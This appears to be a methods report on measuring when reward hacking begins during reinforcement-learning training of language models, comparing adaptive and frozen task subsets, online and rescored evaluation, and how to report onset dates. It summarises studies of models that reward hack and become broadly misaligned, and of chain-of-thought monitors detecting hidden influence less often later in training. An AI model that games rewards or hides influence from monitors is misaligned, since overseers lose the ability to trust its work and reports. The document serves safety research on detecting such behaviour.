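Adaptive evaluation grew out of earlier attempts to compress benchmarks into small fixed sets. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used the results of about 300 models to choose 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions. The researchers could then estimate a new model's full score from its answers to those 100, with an average error of about 2 points. The method chooses questions that represent many others, so it depends on new models having patterns of right and wrong answers similar to those of the earlier models. Polo and colleagues expected larger errors for a model that fails simple questions but answers difficult ones.

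*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman et al., 2025) argues that no fixed set of questions is ideal for a whole training run. Hard questions are uninformative early in training because the model fails nearly all of them, and easy questions become uninformative later because it answers nearly all of them correctly.

Their method uses item response theory, which researchers developed for human exams. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

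p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply success rises with ability. Hofmann and colleagues estimated a and b for every question from the results of 102 earlier models. To evaluate a checkpoint, the software asks one question, updates its estimate of θ, and then asks the question with the largest value of a²p(1 − p). That value is highest for questions with high discrimination that the model has about an even chance of answering correctly. The process continues until the checkpoint has answered the planned number of questions.

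The tests covered six models, with 61 to 94 checkpoints each, and six benchmarks. The table gives results for 100 questions per benchmark. Rank error is how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another that tests the same ability. Variation is the total up-and-down movement of a learning curve divided by its overall change, so a curve that only rises scores about 1.

| Method | Rank error | Variation |
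|---|---|---|
| Random questions, scored by accuracy | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Random questions, scored by estimated ability | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* | 9.8 | 30.5 |
| Adaptive questions | 8.7 | 6.1 |

Most of the improvement in rank error comes from scoring by ability, while most of the reduction in variation comes from adaptive selection. Ten adaptive questions gave a curve nearly as smooth as 500 random ones (variation of 10.7 compared with 10.2). The method also avoided mislabelled questions, because answers to them have little relation to ability. On MMLU, 100 random questions included 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for the adaptive method.

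This is strong evidence for using adaptive items to follow a general ability during pretraining. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the method could also be useful after pretraining, but they excluded models with further training and did not test it there.

### Do these methods suit hack rates?

Methods that rely on earlier models' results tend to fail when new models behave differently. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods of estimating full scores on 19 benchmarks. In one test, the new models were chosen at random from the same pool as the earlier ones. In the other, the earlier models were the weakest half of the pool and the new ones were the top 30%. The table shows average errors with 50 questions.

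| Method | New models similar to earlier ones | New models stronger than earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Best *tinyBenchmarks* method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample with a regression fitted to earlier models | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Random sample with corrected predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The method in the last row predicts the results on unsampled questions, then corrects for the average error on the sampled ones. It was the only method that beat a plain random sample on average in both tests. Even for similar models, the *tinyBenchmarks* method with 50 questions was only as accurate as a plain random sample of 100.

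The onset of hacking resembles the harder test. Checkpoints from before the onset hardly ever hack, so they contain almost no information about which tasks the model will hack first. A team would need results from many earlier runs that did hack. It is unlikely to have close to 102 independent runs, and successive checkpoints of a single run are too similar to count as independent.

Item response theory also assumes that roughly the same tasks are easy for every model. This is often true of models that differ mainly in general knowledge. But a model that discovers a loophole may hack every task that contains it, including some that earlier models never hacked, without hacking "easier" tasks. The selection rule tends to leave out these rarely hacked tasks, because at equal discrimination, a task with a 2% chance of a hack provides about a thirteenth as much information as one with a 50% chance.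 A task with an unusual exploit may also look like a mislabelled question, because hacks on it are unrelated to hacks on other tasks.

Finally, adaptive selection produces an estimated tendency to hack instead of a hack rate. To apply a 10% threshold, the team would have to use the same assumptions to predict the rate on all the tasks it did not score. Adaptive items could still help find early signs of known exploits, because at low rates the method would pick the most easily hacked tasks, much like canaries. A frozen stratified subset is the safer choice for dating the onset of hacking until someone tests adaptive selection on hacking runs.

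### What to freeze besides the items

Keeping the same 32 tasks is not enough if other parts of the evaluation change. Verma's two 500-question evaluations of one agent disagreed by more than 10 points, possibly for this reason. Before the first run, a team should fix:

- the exact prompts, including any system instructions and examples
- the decoding settings, such as temperature and maximum answer length, and the number of rollouts per task
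- the tools, time limits and file permissions, since these decide whether a hack can succeed
- the grader, including the version and instructions of any language model that acts as a judge
- the groups, their weights, the checkpoint schedule and the rule for dating the onset.

A change in the grader can easily shift the measured hack rate. In EleutherAI's early experiments, some flawed checkers had so few tests that honest but buggy code could pass and look like a hack. Such cases made up many of the apparent hacks in one run, and later versions of the dataset produce fewer. If a team switched to an improved version halfway through a run, the measured hack rate would fall even if the model hadn't changed. A team that saves every output can regrade all the checkpoints when it finds a mistake.

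*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) is a good model for such records. Its records include exact source versions, file hashes, random seeds and grading checks, and state which study the researchers planned before seeing the results and which they planned afterwards.

A frozen subset becomes a less fair test as the team uses it to make decisions. Suppose every task has a 5% hack probability and the team tries changes to the training recipe that have no effect. A single evaluation of 32 rollouts shows no hacks 19% of the time. After five such changes, the chance that at least one appears to eliminate hacking is 66%, and after 20 it is 99%. The team may also unintentionally tune its training to those 32 tasks.

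The final hack rate should therefore come from tasks that played no part in these decisions. With 500 tasks in total, the 468 outside the monitoring subset can serve this purpose, and one rollout on each would measure a 5% rate with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. The team has to reweight the groups, because the monitoring subset took a larger share of some than of others. It should also use these 468 tasks rarely, since each decision based on them reintroduces the same bias.

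### Building and checking a subset

1. Decide what the curve is for and how large an error in the onset date would be acceptable, for example 10 training steps.
2. Divide the tasks into a few groups by exploit type or difficulty, with one group for tasks that have no known loophole. Keep near-copies of a task together, so that they do not end up in both the monitoring and reporting sets.
3. Start with a sample proportional to group size. Increase the smallest important groups to about eight tasks, and check how much precision this costs if hacking turns out to be equally common everywhere.
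4. Draw the tasks at random within each group. Reserve the rest for final reporting, and keep both sets out of the training data.
5. Test the design on an earlier run with full-set scores at several checkpoints. Draw 1,000 subsets by the same rule, date the onset with each, and see how many dates fall within the acceptable error. If too few do, add tasks before adding rollouts, unless the hack rates within each group are nearly equal.
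6. Use a new random draw for the real subset, not the one that best matched the earlier run. Zhang and colleagues found that choosing the best of 10,000 random subsets reduced the average error only from 2.9 to 2.7 points for similar models, and left it at 12.8 points for stronger ones.
7. Freeze the subset and settings, then compare its scores with the full set on a second run, at checkpoints before, during and after the onset.
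8. During training, plot each group separately and read the outputs that the grader marks as hacks, along with some that it does not. If a new exploit appears, add a group for it in the next version of the subset, and score at least one run with both versions so that the old and new curves can be compared.

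## Scoring during training or rescoring saved checkpoints

Scoring during training (online evaluation) gives a team results while it can still stop the run. Rescoring saved checkpoints afterward allows many more tasks and samples, but the results come too late to change the run. The clearest measurement of what rescoring adds comes from outside AI safety, in the grid-world study *Memory or a Clock?* by Rodrigo Reveron-Fonseca, who scored every checkpoint both ways.

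### How much of a score changes on replay

Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of agent, one with memory and one without, to pick up a red ball on small maps. Each kind had 30 runs, using the same 30 seeds for both. Each checkpoint played 32 maps during training, and the finished agent also played 64 test maps. Three later replays used the same weights but new random numbers for choosing actions.

The analysis splits the result of seed s on map m in replay r into five parts:

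y = μ + aₛ + bₘ + (ab)ₛₘ + eₛₘᵣ

Here μ is the average success rate, aₛ is how much better or worse the agent from seed s is than average, and bₘ is how easy map m is for every agent. The interaction (ab)ₛₘ covers maps that suit one agent more than another. The last term, e, is evaluation noise, which makes the same weights succeed on a map in one replay and fail in the next.

The table gives the variances for the finished agents without memory. Averaging over 64 maps divides the interaction and noise variances by 64 but does not change the variance between seeds.

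| Source | Variance in one episode | Variance in a 64-map score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | 58% |
| Seed and map interaction | 0.0184 | 0.0003 | 5% |
| Evaluation noise | 0.1313 | 0.0021 | 37% |

Map difficulty is the second-largest source of variance in one episode, at 0.0911, but it cancels when all agents play the same maps. It still matters for claims about new maps, where estimating these agents' success rate to within 5 points would take about 140 maps, even with unlimited seeds.

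Evaluation noise made up only 16% of the variance between runs for the agents with memory, and 25% for the gap between the two kinds of agent, so most of the variation in final scores was real. The replays barely changed the averages, which went from 84.0% to 83.9% with memory and from 58.9% to 58.7% without. Verma's scores fell on the second measurement because the first had been used to choose which checkpoint to report. Reveron-Fonseca always tested the last checkpoint, so the original scores were not inflated by picking a lucky one.

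The yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task was much less reliable. Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of its variance, and replaying the same checkpoints changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. The next table shows how many pairs of runs an experimenter would need to detect a gap between the two kinds of agent 80% of the time.

| Measure | 10-point gap, one evaluation | 10-point gap, three evaluations | 5-point gap, one evaluation |
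|---|---|---|---|
| Final success | 11 | 9 | 43 |
| Average height of the learning curve | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Task acquired | 93 | 46 | 369 |

Replays help the verdict far more than they help final success. If the 76% is accurate, unlimited replays would reduce the 93 pairs to about 22. That estimate is rough because the confidence interval for real differences between seeds includes zero.

The verdict was so noisy partly because training stopped while the agents were still near the threshold. An agent had to reach 75% success twice in a row, and the agents with memory were only slightly above 80% when training ended after 200,000 interactions. Replay noise on 32 maps is about 5 points, so many late checkpoints were within one or two standard errors of the threshold. When Reveron-Fonseca trained 20 new agents with memory for 300,000 interactions, all 20 acquired the task. The 76% therefore describes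 runs that ended close to the threshold, but a rule for dating when an agent acquires a task always depends on checkpoints near the threshold.

### When every replay gives the same score

Evaluation noise can also be zero. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) broke down the sources of variance for a software agent trained with reinforcement learning, using three draws of training data and eight seeds per draw in each of three settings. Scoring the same checkpoint twice always gave the same result. Training seeds explained at most 10% of the variance, and most of the rest came from the data draw and unexplained differences between runs.

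This conflicts with the grid-world result less than it seems to, because Reveron-Fonseca's seeds also set the order of the training maps and the actions the agent tried, so they covered some of the variation that the software-agent study counts separately. A team can't apply either set of percentages to its own experiment, but it can measure the equivalent percentages with a few runs and replays.

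If a model always picks its most likely next word, scoring the same checkpoint again gives the same result, but a tiny change in the weights can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The scores are then noisy between neighbouring checkpoints. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) found that, in language models that fill in text in parallel, scores from a single deterministic answer varied more across checkpoints than scores from several samples, particularly on a mathematics test. Several samples per task are therefore a better basis for a learning curve than one deterministic answer.

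### How safety experiments measure their curves

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learn to reward hack on coding tasks can become broadly misaligned. Two studies with open models started from this paper.

Golechha and colleagues adapted its six misalignment tests. They tracked hack rates throughout training but tested most runs for misalignment at a single hand-picked checkpoint just after hacking peaked. Testing one checkpoint can show that a model became misaligned, but not whether misalignment began before, with or after hacking. They scored every checkpoint of one run, but that run produced one of their most misaligned models, so its curve may not be typical.

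In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent misalignment by first training a model on synthetic documents that present reward hacking as acceptable. The model endorsed this view when asked, but after learning to hack, it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. The researchers tracked misalignment throughout training in several runs per condition, and the average curve rose at about the same time as the hack rate.

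Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) made new measurements on the checkpoints that Golechha and colleagues released. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, they added a passing remark, such as a criticism of one software library, to coding tasks. They recorded how often the remark changed the model's choice of library and how often a monitor reading the model's reasoning detected the influence.

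| Olmo 7B checkpoint | Before reinforcement learning | Step 20 | Step 100 | Step 480 | Step 1,000 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice changed | 41% | 28% | 28% | 33% | 19% | 22% |
| Monitor noticed, when the choice changed | 75% | 75% | 42% | 50% | 33% | 25% |

They call the decline "suggestive rather than conclusive" because each checkpoint had few cases, but they do not give the counts. If a checkpoint had 20 changed choices, a detection rate of 25% would have a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 47%, which would include the rates at steps 100 and 1,000. The fall from 75% to 25% may well be real, but these results are too imprecise to show when it happened. The detection rate is also measured on different cases at each checkpoint, because the model changes its choice on different tasks as training proceeds. The other model they tested, GPT-OSS 120B, showed no such decline,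 with detection rates between 88% and 94%.

The next table compares these protocols with two from earlier sections.

| Study | Basis of each point | Interval | Runs | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues, hack rate | Training rollouts, number not stated | Throughout training | 2 per model in the synthetic-document setting | Separate curves for the two seeds |
| Golechha and colleagues, misalignment | Several tests, items and samples not stated | All checkpoints in one run, one checkpoint in the others | 2 per model in the synthetic-document setting | 95% intervals at the chosen checkpoint |
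| Jose and Stastny, misalignment | 101 audit scenarios, and 100 samples on each of two other tests | Several checkpoints over 24 steps | 5 per condition, or 4 with synthetic documents | Standard error across runs |
| Duzan and Cooper Stickland | Coding tasks with a remark, number not stated | 20 to 520 steps | 1 series per model | None |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 240 sentences with 3 completions each | Every 5 steps, by their description | 23 runs of 12 models | Significance test against a control |
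| Wang and colleagues, CHERRL | Training rollouts | Every step, averaged over five | 1 per dataset and bias | Range over 12 pairs of thresholds |

The uncertainties in the last column are not comparable. A standard error across runs describes how much the result might differ if the experiment were repeated, while the CHERRL range shows only how the choice of threshold changes the date in one run.

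Studies also differ in how they choose which checkpoint to report. In OpenAI's study of persona features, Wang and colleagues scored every checkpoint of their reinforcement-learning runs for misalignment. For runs that rewarded bad advice or insecure code, they generally reported the last checkpoint whose share of incoherent answers was below a limit. For runs that rewarded good answers, they picked a checkpoint shortly after the reward levelled off. The two groups could therefore have trained for different amounts. This hardly affects their conclusion, because the second group never showed misalignment, but it would matter when comparing two similar rates.

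### What each method can and cannot do

A team has four sources of data for a learning curve.

| | Training rollouts | Monitoring subset | Regraded training outputs | Rescored checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the result stop the run? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Are the prompts the same at every step? | No | Yes, if the subset is fixed | No | Yes |
| Can the team add samples later? | No | No | No | Yes |
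| Can the team change the grader later? | Only if it saved the outputs | Only if it saved the outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Which steps does it cover? | All | Scheduled evaluations | All, if the team logged them | Saved checkpoints |
| What is the main cost? | Grading | Pauses or extra hardware | Regrading | Storage and new rollouts |

Scoring training rollouts adds almost no compute, but their prompts change from step to step. Some training methods, including the one Golechha and colleagues used, also discard prompts on which every rollout earns the same reward, because the model learns nothing from comparing those rollouts. If a team calculated its hack rate after this filter, a problem that the model always hacked would drop out of the curve just when hacking became most common. The team should therefore count hacks before the filter.

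Regrading saved outputs takes little compute and covers training steps at which nobody saved the weights. The CHERRL study used such logs to determine when hacking occurred. However, regrading cannot show what the model would have done on other prompts.

Rescoring also measures every checkpoint with the same procedure. In an example from outside AI safety, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) reproduced a model that learns to predict movement in a simulated two-room environment. In the training logs, scores for how well a simple formula could read the agent's position from the network's internal activity ranged from 0.9305 to 0.9974. When Singh tested the same networks on identical images with one procedure, the scores differed by only 0.0006. The differences in the logs were therefore an artifact of measurement.

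But rescoring can introduce errors if the procedure changes. Singh changed only how the software defined the goal, and the success rate fell from 84% to 8% on the same 50 episodes with the same weights. Rescoring with the same settings would also have repeated a fault in Singh's first training runs, in which one layer of the network behaved differently during evaluation than during training. This inflated the reported validation error by up to 300 times.

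The storage needed for checkpoints depends on whether training changes all the weights or only a small adapter. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so 200 full checkpoints need 2.8 terabytes. If the adapter has 1% as many weights as the model, 200 adapter checkpoints need 28 gigabytes. Scoring requires only the weights, so the team can delete the much larger files needed to resume training.

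Rescoring cannot measure the model at a step between two saved checkpoints, but the team can sometimes repeat the run with the same seed and save more often. Reveron-Fonseca repeated six runs this way on a laptop processor, and the final weights matched bit for bit. Larger systems are often harder to reproduce exactly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which studies ways to prevent reward hacking in a small simulated environment, warns that its software can produce different runs even with fixed seeds. If the repeated run differs from the original, its intermediate checkpoints belong to a new run with its own onset.

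### Why the run is the unit

Taking more samples from a checkpoint measures that model more precisely, but it doesn't show what a repeat of the training would produce. For example, the two runs by Golechha and colleagues scored 65% and 39% on one misalignment test. If each score came from 100 samples, pooling all 200 would give an average of 52% with a standard error of 3.5 points. Treating each run as one observation gives the same average with a standard error of 13 points. With only two runs, a conventional 95% interval would then cover every possible rate.

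Jose and Stastny report both kinds of interval. For the error bars in their main comparison, they pool evaluation samples from all runs, which they acknowledge can understate the differences between runs. In an appendix, they reduce each run to a single score. The four runs that started with synthetic documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without them scored 0.25 to 0.36, so the two ranges did not overlap.

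They then used an exact permutation test. Nine scores can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and only the actual division gives a difference as large as the one observed. The p-value is therefore 1/126, or about 0.008, the smallest this design can produce. With very small groups, there are so few possible divisions that even the most extreme result would be weak evidence.

| Runs in each group | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
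|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.03 |
| 4 and 5 | 126 | 0.008 |

With two runs per group, this test cannot reach the usual 0.05 significance level, no matter how many questions the team asks. Other tests can give smaller p-values, but they require assumptions about how run scores vary.

Jose and Stastny's four runs appear to share a single starting model, already trained on the synthetic documents. The runs therefore show how much results vary when the reinforcement learning is repeated, but not how much they would vary if the document training were repeated too. For a claim about the documents, each run should repeat the whole procedure, starting with the document training.

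*Why2Speak* (2026) shows that a single training run can be misleading. It trained a model three times with a reward for accuracy and three times with a reward for faithful reasoning, then measured how strongly the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. The accuracy runs scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Each result was statistically significant within its own run, but the effect of the accuracy reward changed sign between runs, so an experimenter with only one accuracy run could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which run it was.

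Forty checkpoints from the same run, with 500 rollouts each, give only one observation of when hacking begins, because the checkpoints are not separate runs. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) treats three models trained with different seeds as three runs, and steps 10, 50 and 250 of one training process as points on one curve. It never counts repeated answers as extra seeds.

The average curve can also hide the order of events. Suppose that in every run, misalignment jumps two steps after hacking begins, but hacking begins anywhere from step 8 to step 16. Both average curves will rise gradually over much the same steps, so the lag will be hard to see. If the team counts each run's steps from when hacking begins, the lag becomes visible. Jose and Stastny's averages support a link between hacking and misalignment, but a separate curve for each run would be better evidence of which came first.

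### Monitoring cheaply, then rescoring densely

Developers already use small evaluations to decide where to look more closely. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how one team chose among checkpoints of a model that suggests code edits. The team scored every 100th training step on 19 cases based on earlier failures. In later stages of training, they also scored every 10th step near promising checkpoints. They then tested the best candidates on four larger benchmarks, and after that with human testers and in experiments with users.

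This works for finding a good model because the later stages catch a checkpoint that was lucky on the 19 cases. A good but unlucky checkpoint may be dropped. If a checkpoint would pass 90% of such cases, it has an 11% chance of passing 15 or fewer out of 19. Losing it does little harm when neighbouring checkpoints are almost as good. But when the goal is to date an onset, a falsely low score can send the search to the wrong part of the run.

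A search can also date a behavior too early. In the CHERRL study, Wang and colleagues compared their detection agent with general coding agents that searched the same logs. One coding agent, based on Claude Opus, placed the start of the format shortcut at step 121, but the reference date was step 301. Another, based on Claude Haiku, dated self-praise in medical answers to step 158 instead of step 460. Wang and colleagues attribute such early dates to superficial cues.

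The hypothetical run from the first section can illustrate a two-stage protocol for hacking. It has 500 tasks and 90-second rollouts, with 16 rollouts running at a time. The run lasts 400 steps, and the team saves a checkpoint every 2 steps.

| Stage | Checkpoints scored | Rollouts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training: 32 tasks, 4 rollouts each, every 10 steps | 40 | 5,120 | 8 hours |
| Afterwards: all 500 tasks, once each, every 50 steps from step 0 | 9 | 4,500 | 7 hours |
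| All 500 tasks, every 10 steps in the 50-step interval with the suspected onset and the one on either side | 12 | 6,000 | 9 hours |
| All 500 tasks, every 2 steps in the 10-step interval with the crossing | 4 | 2,000 | 3 hours |

Rescoring takes about 20 hours in total, compared with six and a half days to score all 201 checkpoints on the full set. At a hack rate of 10%, sampling noise in each rescored point is at most 1.3 percentage points. If the rate rises by half a point per step, that error can still shift the estimated date of the change by up to about 3 steps, so the last stage is worthwhile only for faster changes. If the team had saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, scoring all of them would take only 32 hours. Scoring everything would then be simpler and would remove the risk of searching in the wrong place.

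The alarm during training should be sensitive, because a false alarm only leads to some extra rescoring. For example, the team could investigate whenever it sees at least two hacks among the 128 rollouts. If results are independent, this alarm goes off 90% of the time at a checkpoint with a 3% hack rate on the monitored tasks. If the rate stayed at 0.1%, about a quarter of runs would have at least one false alarm in 40 checkpoints. A team that wants to stop training automatically should use a stricter rule for that decision.

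Several precautions keep the second stage from merely confirming the first:

- **Score the 50-step grid in every run, including runs without an alarm.** Otherwise the team will remove false alarms but never find missed onsets, and hacking will look rarer than it is. Medical researchers call this verification bias. The grid covers all 500 tasks, so it can find hacks on tasks outside the monitoring subset.
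- **Do not assume that hacking begins only once.** In some of Golechha and colleagues' long runs, the model learned to hack, lost almost all its reward and then learned to hack again. A search that keeps halving the interval could find either onset. An episode that lasts 30 steps also has a 40% chance of falling between two points on a 50-step grid, so the team should check the monitoring curve and the training outputs as well.
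- **Generate new outputs for the second stage.** If the team reuses the rollouts that triggered the alarm, it also reuses the luck that made them look unusual.
- **Rescore a control run at the same steps.** One of Golechha and colleagues' models drifted slightly towards misalignment even when the training environment allowed no hacks. Without that control, they could have attributed the whole increase to hacking.
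- **Shuffle the outputs before grading and hide the step numbers.** A person who expects hacking after step 60 may read the same output differently before and after it. Shuffling also prevents a gradual change in the grader from looking like a change in the model.

The team should choose the onset rule before the run and apply it to the rescored results. If the online and rescored onset dates differ, the team should publish both, because the difference is direct evidence of how far the small evaluation moved the measured onset.

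### What to report with a curve

A reader needs the following details to judge an onset date:

- the number of tasks, the samples per task, how the team chose the tasks, and whether they stayed the same at every checkpoint
- the last checkpoint before the crossing and the first one after it, since the real crossing could lie anywhere between them
- a separate curve for each run, the number of runs that never crossed, and what the seed controlled
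- whether the error bars describe variation between tasks, outputs or runs
- the grader and its version, and whether the scores come from training or from later rescoring
- the rule for choosing any checkpoint that the team reports on its own
- the model's success at the intended task.

Task success matters because a flat hack rate can mean the model learned very little. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* found no reward hacking in its runs with a learned approval signal, but notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Those runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the work the paper extends.

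A finished report might present the result like this, with invented numbers: "On all 500 tasks, with one rollout each, the hack rate passed 10% in seven of ten runs. The earliest crossing was between steps 60 and 62 and the latest between steps 138 and 140. The other three runs had not crossed by step 400. The online evaluation with 32 tasks placed the crossings 4 to 30 steps later." A reader could see from this how much of the uncertainty comes from the evaluation and how much from the training runs.
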